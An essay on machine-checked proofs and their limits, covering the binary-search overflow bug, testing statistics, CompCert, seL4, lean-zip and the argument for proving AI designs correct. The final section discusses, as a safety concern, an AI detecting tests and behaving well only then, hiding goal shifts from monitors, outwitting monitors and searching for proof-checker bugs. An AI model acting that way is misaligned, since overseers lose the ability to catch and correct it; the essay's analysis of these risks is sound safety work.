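# Machine-checked proofs of AI designs, and the gap between the ideal computer and the real one

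## What it means to prove a design correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must do or never do. They build a mathematical model of the system and prove that the model meets the specification. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out a basic method for proving programs correct. Engineers have since verified a compiler and an operating-system kernel. Chlipala reports in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* that they have also verified the arithmetic behind most of the secure connections the Chrome browser makes. *Formal Methods*, by the software company Galois, also lists airliner collision-avoidance systems that rely on neural networks.

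Galois compares the method with geometry. A proof of Pythagoras' theorem covers all right triangles at once, so nobody has to measure them one by one, and a proof about a program covers all its inputs in the same way. But the theorem holds for ideal triangles, and a carpenter's triangle is only roughly ideal. A proof about a program likewise holds for an idealised computer, which the real computer running the program only approximates.

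### From a wish to a running chip

Suppose a programmer wants to find a number x quickly in a long sorted array. This goal is too vague for a proof because it leaves open questions such as what should happen if x is missing. A specification settles them. In *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, Meyer uses a specification that requires the program to return a position of x in the array, or zero if x is absent. The implementation is the program that is supposed to meet the specification. Here it is binary search, which looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain x, and repeats with the other half until it finds x or has nothing left to search.

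A program's meaning depends on a machine model, an idealised computer with exact rules for what each instruction does. These rules define, for example, what "+" returns and what happens when the program reads beyond the end of an array. A proof of correctness is a sequence of logical steps showing, from these rules, that the program meets its specification for every input the specification allows.

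People are poor judges of long arguments on paper, so verification engineers prefer machine-checked proofs. They write the proof out in full in a formal logic, and a program checks each step. This program is part of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL. The small part that decides whether to accept a proof is called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Proof assistants also include programs called tactics, which search for proofs automatically. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated, but nobody has to trust them because, as ammkrn explains in a note on Lean, any proof they produce must still pass the kernel's check. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and a kernel can check only whether the proof is valid.

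Below the program lie further steps. A compiler translates the text into machine code, and a chip carries out the code. The whole route looks like this:

wish → specification → program → machine code → chip design → physical chip

In the middle of this route, engineers can prove that the program meets the specification, that the machine code does what the program does, and that the circuit design executes machine code correctly. No theorem can show that the specification captures what people wanted or that the physical chip behaves as designed, because neither people's wishes nor physical chips are formal objects. Hoare already recognized the limit at the hardware end. He wrote that once somebody has proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, users can predict the results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

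Few projects prove every link. A proof's trusted base is everything unproved that must be right for the conclusion to hold of the running system. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, publish theirs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code meets an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. On some processor architectures, a further proof now connects the C code to the binary, so users there no longer need to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the assumption that the hardware works as the model predicts. That leaves far less to inspect than a whole operating-system kernel.

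### The midpoint of a binary search

On each pass, binary search has to compute a middle position. If low and high are the first and last positions still in play, the obvious formula is (low + high)/2, rounded down. Hoare's notation gives a compact way to state what the formula must achieve:

0 ≤ low ≤ high { mid := (low + high)/2 } low ≤ mid ≤ high

The condition on the left is the precondition, the braces hold the program, and the condition on the right describes the result. The line means that if the precondition holds and the program finishes, the condition on the right holds afterwards. Hoare's rule for assignments reduces the proof to arithmetic. We replace mid with its formula in the condition on the right, then show that the precondition implies the new condition.

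The proof starts from low ≤ high, which gives low + low ≤ low + high ≤ high + high. Dividing by 2 gives low ≤ (low + high)/2 ≤ high. Rounding down cannot make the value larger than high, and it cannot make it smaller than low because low is a whole number.

The rest of the correctness proof depends on mid lying between low and high. This ensures that the program never reads outside the array. Each pass discards mid and everything on one side of it, so the remaining range keeps shrinking and the loop must end. Finally, the proof needs a loop invariant, a property that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Here the invariant is that x does not appear outside the range from low to high, so if that range becomes empty, x is not in the array.

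### The same formula on a 32-bit machine

Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), and also tested it. Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the program contained a bug. The same bug was in Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

The fault is in the midpoint calculation. In the specification text from OpenJDK (2020), Java's ordinary integer type, int, is a 32-bit signed number, so its largest value is 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1). A sum above that limit wraps around, which in effect subtracts 2³² (4,294,967,296) from it. Java gives no warning when this happens, according to a coding guide from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI).

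If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, both numbers and their midpoint, 1,550,000,000, fit in a signed 32-bit integer. Their sum, 3,100,000,000, is too large and wraps to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, which is not a valid array position, so a Java program stops with an error, while in C the results are unpredictable. The bug appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which Bloch remarks were inconceivable in the 1980s.

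The proof was mathematically valid. It relied on half of low + low being low, which is true of mathematical integers. On the 32-bit machine, low + low overflows to −1,294,967,296, and half of that is −647,483,648. A proof assistant would also have correctly accepted the argument if its user had declared low and high as unbounded integers. The error was in the machine model, which left out overflow on the real machine. Bentley knew that his proof did not cover this. In a 1983 article that Meyer quotes, he called it "unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would prove the program free of word overflow, among other runtime errors.

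Hoare had described the problem in 1969. He noted that when a sum is too large, a real computer might wrap round, return the largest number it can hold, or never complete the operation. Each of these behaviours is a different machine model. The table shows the results of the obvious formula and the one Bloch recommends, low + (high − low)/2, for the same two numbers.

| Machine model | low + high | (low + high)/2 | low + (high − low)/2 |
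|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded integers | 3,100,000,000 | 1,550,000,000 | 1,550,000,000 |
| 32 bits, wraps round (Java) | −1,194,967,296 | −597,483,648 | 1,550,000,000 |
| 32 bits, stays at the largest value | 2,147,483,647 | 1,073,741,823 | 1,550,000,000 |
| 32 bits, never completes | no result | no result | 1,550,000,000 |

Hoare's statement about the obvious formula remains true in the bottom row because it applies only if the program finishes. It doesn't guarantee that the user gets an answer. Hoare advised proving programs from axioms that hold on all such machines, or else writing the overflow rule into the precondition, so that anyone who moved the program to a different computer could see what it depended on.

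Bloch's formula makes the theorem true again on the bounded machine. Let M be the largest number that fits, and suppose 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ M. Then high − low lies between 0 and M, so it fits. Let d be half of that difference, rounded down. Since d lies between 0 and high − low, low + d lies between low and high, so it fits too. Every step stays in range, so the machine's arithmetic gives the same result as ordinary arithmetic. The proof depends on the condition 0 ≤ low. If low = −2,000,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000, the difference high − low overflows on a machine that wraps round, and the formula returns −2,147,483,648, which is below low.

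Some verification tools now let the user choose how integer arithmetic is modeled. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, can treat integers as unbounded, let them wrap silently as Java does, or let them wrap and report an error wherever overflow is possible. By default it uses unbounded integers for the specification and reports possible overflows in the code. With these defaults it flags (lo+hi)/2 and accepts lo + (hi−lo)/2.

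Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search* records that programmers have argued since Bloch's post about whether the bug lies in binary search or in the integer type. The answer hardly matters for the proof, because either rewriting the formula to suit the machine or running it with integers that never overflow makes the model match the machine.

### Theorems and devices

A test of the midpoint code shows that one computer gave the right answer for the inputs somebody tried, while a proof shows that, on the machine model, the code gives the right answer for every input. Neither is enough to establish that the computer on this desk will compute midpoints correctly tomorrow, because that is a prediction about a physical object.

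Tests and proofs miss different errors. Meyer points out that even a million successful tests do not prove a program correct, though a single failed test refutes it. Even a program that only multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. But a test runs on the real machine, with its real arithmetic. Searching an array of 1.6 billion elements for something near its end would have exposed the midpoint bug on the second pass through the loop, regardless of any proof. Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program even after proving it correct.

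The philosopher Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that algorithms are logical structures and so can be proved correct, but that programs are causal things, and verification cannot completely guarantee their performance even in theory. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that this objection applies only to someone who would abandon testing altogether. He adds that mathematics clearly does apply to the physical world, since E = mc² is also a theorem. Paulson's argument is stronger. A proof shows that if the machine behaves as the model describes, the program meets its specification. Fetzer is right that no proof can establish that the machine behaves that way. But engineers can check that separately by testing and measuring the hardware, and they no longer have to check the program's logic input by input.

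The practical danger is that somebody sells the conclusion and leaves out the condition. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, discussed Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed for safety-critical uses and meant from the start to verify formally. As chips came onto the market with the label "mathematically proved", Cohn urged readers to watch for unqualified claims and for sellers who did not explain what anyone had verified. Confidence in a proved design can leak away in four places:

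- The specification may omit something that matters, as happened when an American missile-warning system reported a Soviet attack because its designers, Smith recounts, had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect radar.
- The proof checker may contain a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement.
- The machine model may differ from the machine that runs the program, as unbounded integers differ from Java's.
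- The physical hardware may depart from its own design, for instance when a cosmic ray turns a stored 0 into a 1 (a bit flip), in which case, the seL4 developers warn, the predictions of their proof no longer apply.

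## How much confidence testing gives and how much a proof adds

Testing gives enough confidence in most software, because an occasional failure does little harm. Some systems must almost never fail, and their engineers state the requirement as a number. The most quoted number comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years at this failure rate, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of them suffers such a failure. The paper does not find the limit unreasonable, since an airliner has many critical systems and each adds to the risk. It also mentions a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour.

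The aviation rule left out software faults. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers put numbers on the other risks. A program can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and is either right or wrong on a given input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from the program's surroundings, which send it an unpredictable stream of inputs. The program fails whenever one of those inputs triggers a fault that was there from the start.

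### What a run without failures shows

Let p be the probability that the system fails in one trial, where a trial might be an input, a flight or an hour of operation. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. The values that remain satisfy

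(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

p ≤ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The table applies the rule to hours of operation.

| Required failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Testing one copy | Testing 1,000 copies at once |
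|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These are the best cases, because the tests produce no failures. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to reach the same bound. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

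Butler and Finelli reach a similar result in a different way. They take a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, a limit ten times stricter than the aviation figure, and calculate how long a tester would wait on average to see it fail once. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

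Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believes before the test and updates it with the results. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, they find that the probability of surviving a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million is about one in a thousand. To justify better odds, an observer has to start with stronger beliefs about the program's reliability. In one example, somebody who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins. Such a belief needs grounds, which a proof of the design might provide.

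### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Engineers have tried to reach the same figures with less testing. The simplest way is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to process it, needs only 16 days of testing to meet their requirement. But a digital flight-control system takes ten or more inputs a second, and at that rate the test would again take a million years. Computers have become much faster and cheaper since. Ten thousand machines, each simulating flights at 100 times real speed, would get through three billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) did not think that speed had solved the problem when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The tester now has to trust both the simulated surroundings and the program that checks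 each answer, and an error in either can spoil billions of hours of results.

Testers can also extrapolate from debugging. They record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve, and estimate when the program will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first point in the data and on fewer than 0.1% after programmers had removed six bugs. According to the fitted curve, it would meet the requirement after they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These times are so long because testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error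 only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, run them together, and use the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², although nobody has tested for failure rates below one in a million. But experiments have found evidence against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

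Testers also cannot confirm independence where it matters. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who assumed independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

Testing can still meet more modest goals. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is feasible. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the plant's protection.

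### When the inputs change or somebody picks them

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs in use. Suppose a company in the 1980s had run the binary search with the faulty midpoint on three billion arrays from its customers' records. Every search would have succeeded, and the company could have claimed a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per search. That claim would have been sound for those customers, but the same program would have begun to fail regularly once arrays grew beyond a billion elements.

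Bridge engineers face changing conditions too, but they can test a part under a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that it will bear a lighter one. Software rarely allows this inference, because a program that handles one input correctly can still fail on the next. Littlewood and Strigini point out that programs usually have no single quantity, like load, that a tester could increase. They add that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability at one site from its measured reliability at another.

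Testing gives even less confidence against an attacker. Failure probabilities apply to inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and sends it every time. A fault that random inputs would trigger once in 10¹⁸ tries then has a failure probability of 1, and billions of hours of ordinary use are unlikely to expose it.

A proof covers every input in its specification, so its result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs or who chose it. This is its main advantage over testing, and it holds as far as the machine model and the specification are right. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but thought no such problem yet existed. They expected better techniques to reduce mistakes in proofs but not to close the gap between the model and the real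 product.

Butler and Finelli also point out that no experiment can show whether formal verification or some rival method produces software that meets the 10⁻⁹ standard, because the experiment would need the same impossible test. Testers can still attack verified software with ordinary effort and see where it breaks.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

The best-known attempt began as a study of compilers in general. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the numbers they printed. If one compiler's number differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if every test program has exactly one correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard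 leaves undefined and 52 more that it leaves to the compiler.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. The team made each compiler crash and found that each silently turned some valid program into wrong machine code. This included CompCert, which had a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does.

The faults in CompCert, though, were in parts that had not been proved correct. Six of the wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which reads C and translates it for the later stages. The front end had no proof at that time. One test checked whether −1 is less than or equal to an expression that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's code evaluated it as false because it compared the two as unsigned numbers, and −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. Two further bugs came from the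 model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the real instruction has a 16-bit field that goes down only to −32,768. The model had no such limit because the developers relied on the assembler, the next tool in line, to reject numbers that did not fit. The assembler did reject them, so no faulty program came out.

Csmith found many bugs in the middle section of the other compilers, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. It found none in CompCert's middle section, which had proofs. By early 2011, with the front-end bugs fixed, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error, despite about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer had also extended the proof to cover some of the C rules behind the front-end bugs.

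Six processor-years is a lot of testing, but Csmith's programs covered only part of the language. They had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. In a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer says that after the compiler gained 64-bit integers, Csmith exposed missing cases that made the back end stop with an internal error. These failures do not contradict the proof, which covers the code CompCert produces and does not show that it will always produce some, but they leave the user without a compiled program.

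Unverified compilers could also become very good when tested this way. Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of two such compilers. An early version of LLVM failed on more than 7% of the programs, while version 2.8 miscompiled only about two in a million. Some of that improvement came from fixing bugs found with Csmith, so the version 2.8 figure understates how often LLVM miscompiles other kinds of programs.

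### Three distributed systems

Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, have far more contact with the unverified world than a compiler, which takes in a file and puts out a file. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave wrong results.

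In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list about system safety, Faria (2017) quoted a passage that located these bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer. The shim layer is the unproved code that connects the proved program to the operating system. The team spent more than eight months searching specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

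Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a verified system can contain so many faults. Its proved code still has to send packets through an unverified operating system, and the proof can rest on wrong assumptions about how that operating system behaves. The specification may also guarantee less than users need, for instance by leaving open whether the system carries out a repeated request once or twice. A bug in the proof tools is worse than either, because it can make a failed proof look like a success.

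Fonseca and colleagues contrast the verified protocols, in which they found no bugs, with unverified distributed systems, which had protocol bugs on record. Jones (2017), writing in the same mailing-list thread, objected that this was the wrong comparison and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money and labour. The objection is fair, because proving a protocol takes a lot of work, and the same work spent on testing an unverified system would also have removed bugs. The study does not answer that objection, but it does support a narrower claim, that people who wanted to find bugs in the verified protocols searched for eight months and found none.

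Some projects verify only the protocol and leave programmers to write the code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in programs that implement Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement, even though Raft has a formal specification. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in such cases, but the reasoning is sound. If nobody has proved anything about the code, any line of it could depart from the design.

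### A hundred million runs of lean-zip

In 2026, AI agents working on their own wrote a compression program called lean-zip in Lean and proved parts of it correct. It does the same job as zlib, a widely used compression library. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. (Slides from Lean in June 2026 have a later version, in which the caller sets the size limit.) The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026.

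The programmer removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, so that nothing in the code would reveal that it had been proved. An agent running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, then attacked the remaining code. It used fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of generated inputs, and tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times.

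They found no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip. They did find four inputs that caused crashes, which led to two faults elsewhere:

- **The archive parser.** This module reads the header of a ZIP file, which gives the size of the compressed data, and asks for that much memory without checking the size against the file. A file of 156 bytes that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.
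- **The Lean runtime.** This is the supporting code, written in C++, that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes it reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read a vast amount of data into a space of 23 bytes. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

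The proofs covered compression and decompression, including the DEFLATE format, Huffman coding (which gives frequent symbols shorter codes) and the CRC32 checksum. The archive parser had no theorems. The runtime is part of the trusted base, and its fault is the same kind of error as the midpoint bug.

It also shows that random inputs reveal little about what an attacker's inputs can do. Only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible sizes make the sum wrap, so a size chosen at random would cause this about once in 10¹⁸ tries. But somebody who has read the code can write the largest number into the header. In lean-zip, the oversized request reaches the runtime through the archive parser, so a check in the parser would have blocked both crashes, but other Lean programs would have stayed exposed.

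The 105 million clean runs of the proved code do not establish how likely a memory error is in ordinary use, still less under attack. The rule of three would put the chance below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per run, but it assumes independent runs, and fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones. Those inputs also do not resemble everyday files. Moreover, the fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design already prevents most memory errors, even in programs about which nothing has been proved. The agent itself credited Lean's type system for the clean result. The result is therefore good evidence for writing such software in a language like Lean, but weaker evidence for the theorem, which concerns whether the data comes back unchanged.

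### How far the pattern holds

| System | Who looked, and how hard | Faults found in the proved part | Faults found at its edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Yang and colleagues, about six processor-years | No wrong code | Front end, model of the PowerPC |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | Fonseca and colleagues, more than eight months | None in the protocols | 16, in specifications, shim layers and tools |
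| lean-zip | One programmer with an AI agent, about 19 hours of fuzzing | No memory errors | Archive parser, Lean runtime |

The pattern is consistent, but part of it is true by definition. If a proof is valid and its model is right, the proved part cannot break its specification, so any fault testers find must be somewhere else. The testers were really checking whether the proof tools and the developers' claims were correct. These could have been wrong if, for instance, a proof assistant's kernel had contained a soundness bug.

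Five systems are also a small sample. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method by its record. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Counting all five systems as successes gives 6/7, or about 86%. Even that is generous, because failing to find a fault does not show that there is none. The formula ignores the fact that anyone can check the argument in a proof, which distinguishes proof from other methods. But it shows how far a good record falls short of 10⁻⁹. Better records would help, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

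*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes one such case. In 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, a team finished proving that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between separate programs. The team warned in their paper that the proof might miss a channel if a processor had registers that the kernel never read. Less than a month after they wrote this, a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a channel on the processor for which they had verified seL4. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could in principle use it to signal to another. The theorem remained valid for the model, which did not contain that piece of state. Tests of the kernel's ordinary functions would probably have missed the fault too.

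The studies suggest that proof removes a large class of faults from the part it covers, so testers do best to concentrate on the specification, the unproved code and the assumptions about the machine. A proof does not make the whole product as reliable as the proved part. For example, an archive program can still crash even if its decompressor has been proved correct.

### What proving does to the design

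Writing a proof also changes the design, often for the better, because engineers have to examine every part closely and find faults on the way. Formal analysis exposed a flaw that had gone unnoticed for many years in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to identify each other. Some practitioners believe that most of the benefit of proving comes from this close examination, so that even an unfinished proof is worth having.

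Murray and van Oorschot are more interested in changes that people make so that a proof will go through. Some change the code, and others restrict how customers may use the product. They ask how far these overlap with the changes that would stop real attacks. Changes made for the proof also protect users if the overlap is large. With little overlap, users put up with slower or less capable software and get little security in return. A change could even introduce a new vulnerability that the proof cannot detect.

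seL4 again supplies examples. Its proof about information flow requires users to switch off the mechanism by which devices interrupt the processor, so device drivers have to keep asking whether anything has happened. That makes sense for a system that must keep secrets between hostile programs. For a customer who only wants to keep programs out of each other's memory, it is a heavy restriction, and no theorem covered that milder case. The developers also introduced a new scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, to make the proof possible. It might allow programs to leak information through the timing of their actions, which the proof does not consider.

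Murray and van Oorschot raise these points as questions and give a handful of examples. They do not measure how common harmful changes are, and nobody could list every change that would stop a real attack, because some attacks are still unknown. But their examples show that a verified design needs testing after the proof as well as before it, because the proof may have changed the design.

Sometimes a proof covers an altered design instead of the one in use. Dowling and Paterson set out to prove the security of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. To make standard proof methods apply, they added a message to the exchange in which the two computers agree on their keys, so their proof does not cover the original protocol. One attraction of the original is that this exchange needs only one round trip, and the extra message removes that advantage. Murray and van Oorschot could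 not tell from the proof whether the message stops a real attack or only makes the argument easier.

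## The argument for proving AI designs correct

When a fault turns up in an airliner or a compiler, engineers can ground the fleet or release a patch. The argument for proving AI designs correct concerns systems whose operators might not get that chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, put it forward in the 2000s. It rests on four claims:

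1. Some AI designs must not fail even once.
2. A machine-checked proof stays reliable however long it is.
3. A formal specification can capture what matters.
4. People or machines can produce such proofs for real designs.

Critics mostly accept that long proofs can be reliable. They disagree most about the specification.

### Why one failure might be too many

An AI system that improves its own design could change itself thousands of times, with each version choosing the next change. If each change has an independent 99.9% chance of leaving the system's goals intact, the chance that 1,000 changes in a row all do so is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

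| Successive changes | Chance that all succeed, at 99.9% each | Failure rate per change that would keep the total chance at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | practically zero | 1 in 100 million |

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300 complete runs of 1,000 changes each without a failure. A single failed run might be the disaster that the testing was meant to prevent. A system could also pass by detecting that it is under test and behaving well only then, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

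The 37% assumes that failures are independent and that nobody can undo one. Engineers can make failures easier to undo by keeping backups, limiting what the system controls, and adding monitors that halt it. If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 harmful changes, only one change in 100,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of getting through 1,000 changes returns to 99%. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has doubted that safe AI needs such proofs and that anybody could produce them.

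Yudkowsky's side replies that safeguards against a very capable system may all share a weakness that their designers did not think of. A system whose goals have shifted would also have a reason to hide the shift from the monitor. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and nothing was trying to make them fail. So the need for proof depends on how the AI develops. Ordinary engineering may be enough if the AI changes slowly, under people who can inspect each version and switch it off, but the table applies if the AI changes quickly and can outwit its monitors.

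### Ten thousand steps as reliable as ten

Yudkowsky's remedy for compounding error is deduction. He explained why in a September 2005 mailing-list comment, which Luke Muehlhauser reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). If the axioms are consistent, he wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, since "there are no independent sources of failure". He acknowledged that proof does not bring certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent.

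A person who misjudges one step in every thousand has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%, chance of reading a 10,000-step argument without a mistake. A proof assistant's kernel applies the same few rules to every step. If q is the probability that something common to all the steps is wrong, such as the axioms or the kernel itself, then the conclusion follows with probability at least 1 − q, however long the proof is. A machine-checked proof can still fail, but it replaces thousands of separate chances of failure with a single shared one, which people can study and reduce.

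In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) compared this with chip design. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after making it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct beforehand. At the time, neither people nor programs could do this alone, because people overlook mistakes in a proof of billions of steps and automatic provers had too many possible proofs to search. The engineers chose the intermediate results, and the machine checked every step between them. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to do both jobs might rewrite itself many times and still keep its goals.

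Proofs checked only by people are not this reliable. Muehlhauser cites a digital signature scheme whose designers published a four-page security proof in 2007. Other cryptographers broke the scheme in 2009, and the proof turned out to contain an error. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took a year to repair, according to Anthropic's announcement of its own computer-checked proof of the theorem.

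The shared risk q still needs attention, because a soundness bug in the kernel would undermine every step at once. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, thinks such a bug is unlikely to matter in practice. A false result would get through only if an AI's wrong proof exploited an unknown error in the checker, and he considers it far more likely that people will prove the wrong thing. His argument is good for honest mistakes, but it is weaker if an AI searches for anything the checker will accept, because that search might find the bug.

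The argument itself also has a limit, because ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten only if they all lead to the same specification. If each of 1,000 changes adds a feature with its own specification, somebody has 1,000 chances to leave something out, and the risk of error compounds again.

### A true theorem and a broken cipher

Muehlhauser uses an example from cryptography to show how a specification can omit something vital. In Michael Rabin's encryption system, the sender squares the message, divides the result by a large number n and transmits the remainder. The number n is the product of two secret primes, and the owner of the primes can work back to the square root. In 1979 Rabin proved that anybody who could break the system could also factor n, which mathematicians believe to be very hard. Soon afterwards Ronald Rivest pointed out that the system is much easier to break if an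 attacker can trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

When n = 77, the attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares with that remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner's machine returns one of them, but has no way to determine which one the attacker picked. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35 and finds the largest number that divides both 35 and 77. That number is 7, one of the secret primes. If it returns 32, the same steps reveal the other prime, 11. Answers of 10 or 67 reveal nothing, but the attacker can try again with another number. The method works equally well when n has hundreds of digits.

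Rabin's theorem remained true, and its proof even provided the method of attack. The proof shows how to turn any method of decrypting into a method of factoring, and the attacker used the owner's machine to decrypt. The specification did not cover an attacker who could request decryptions.

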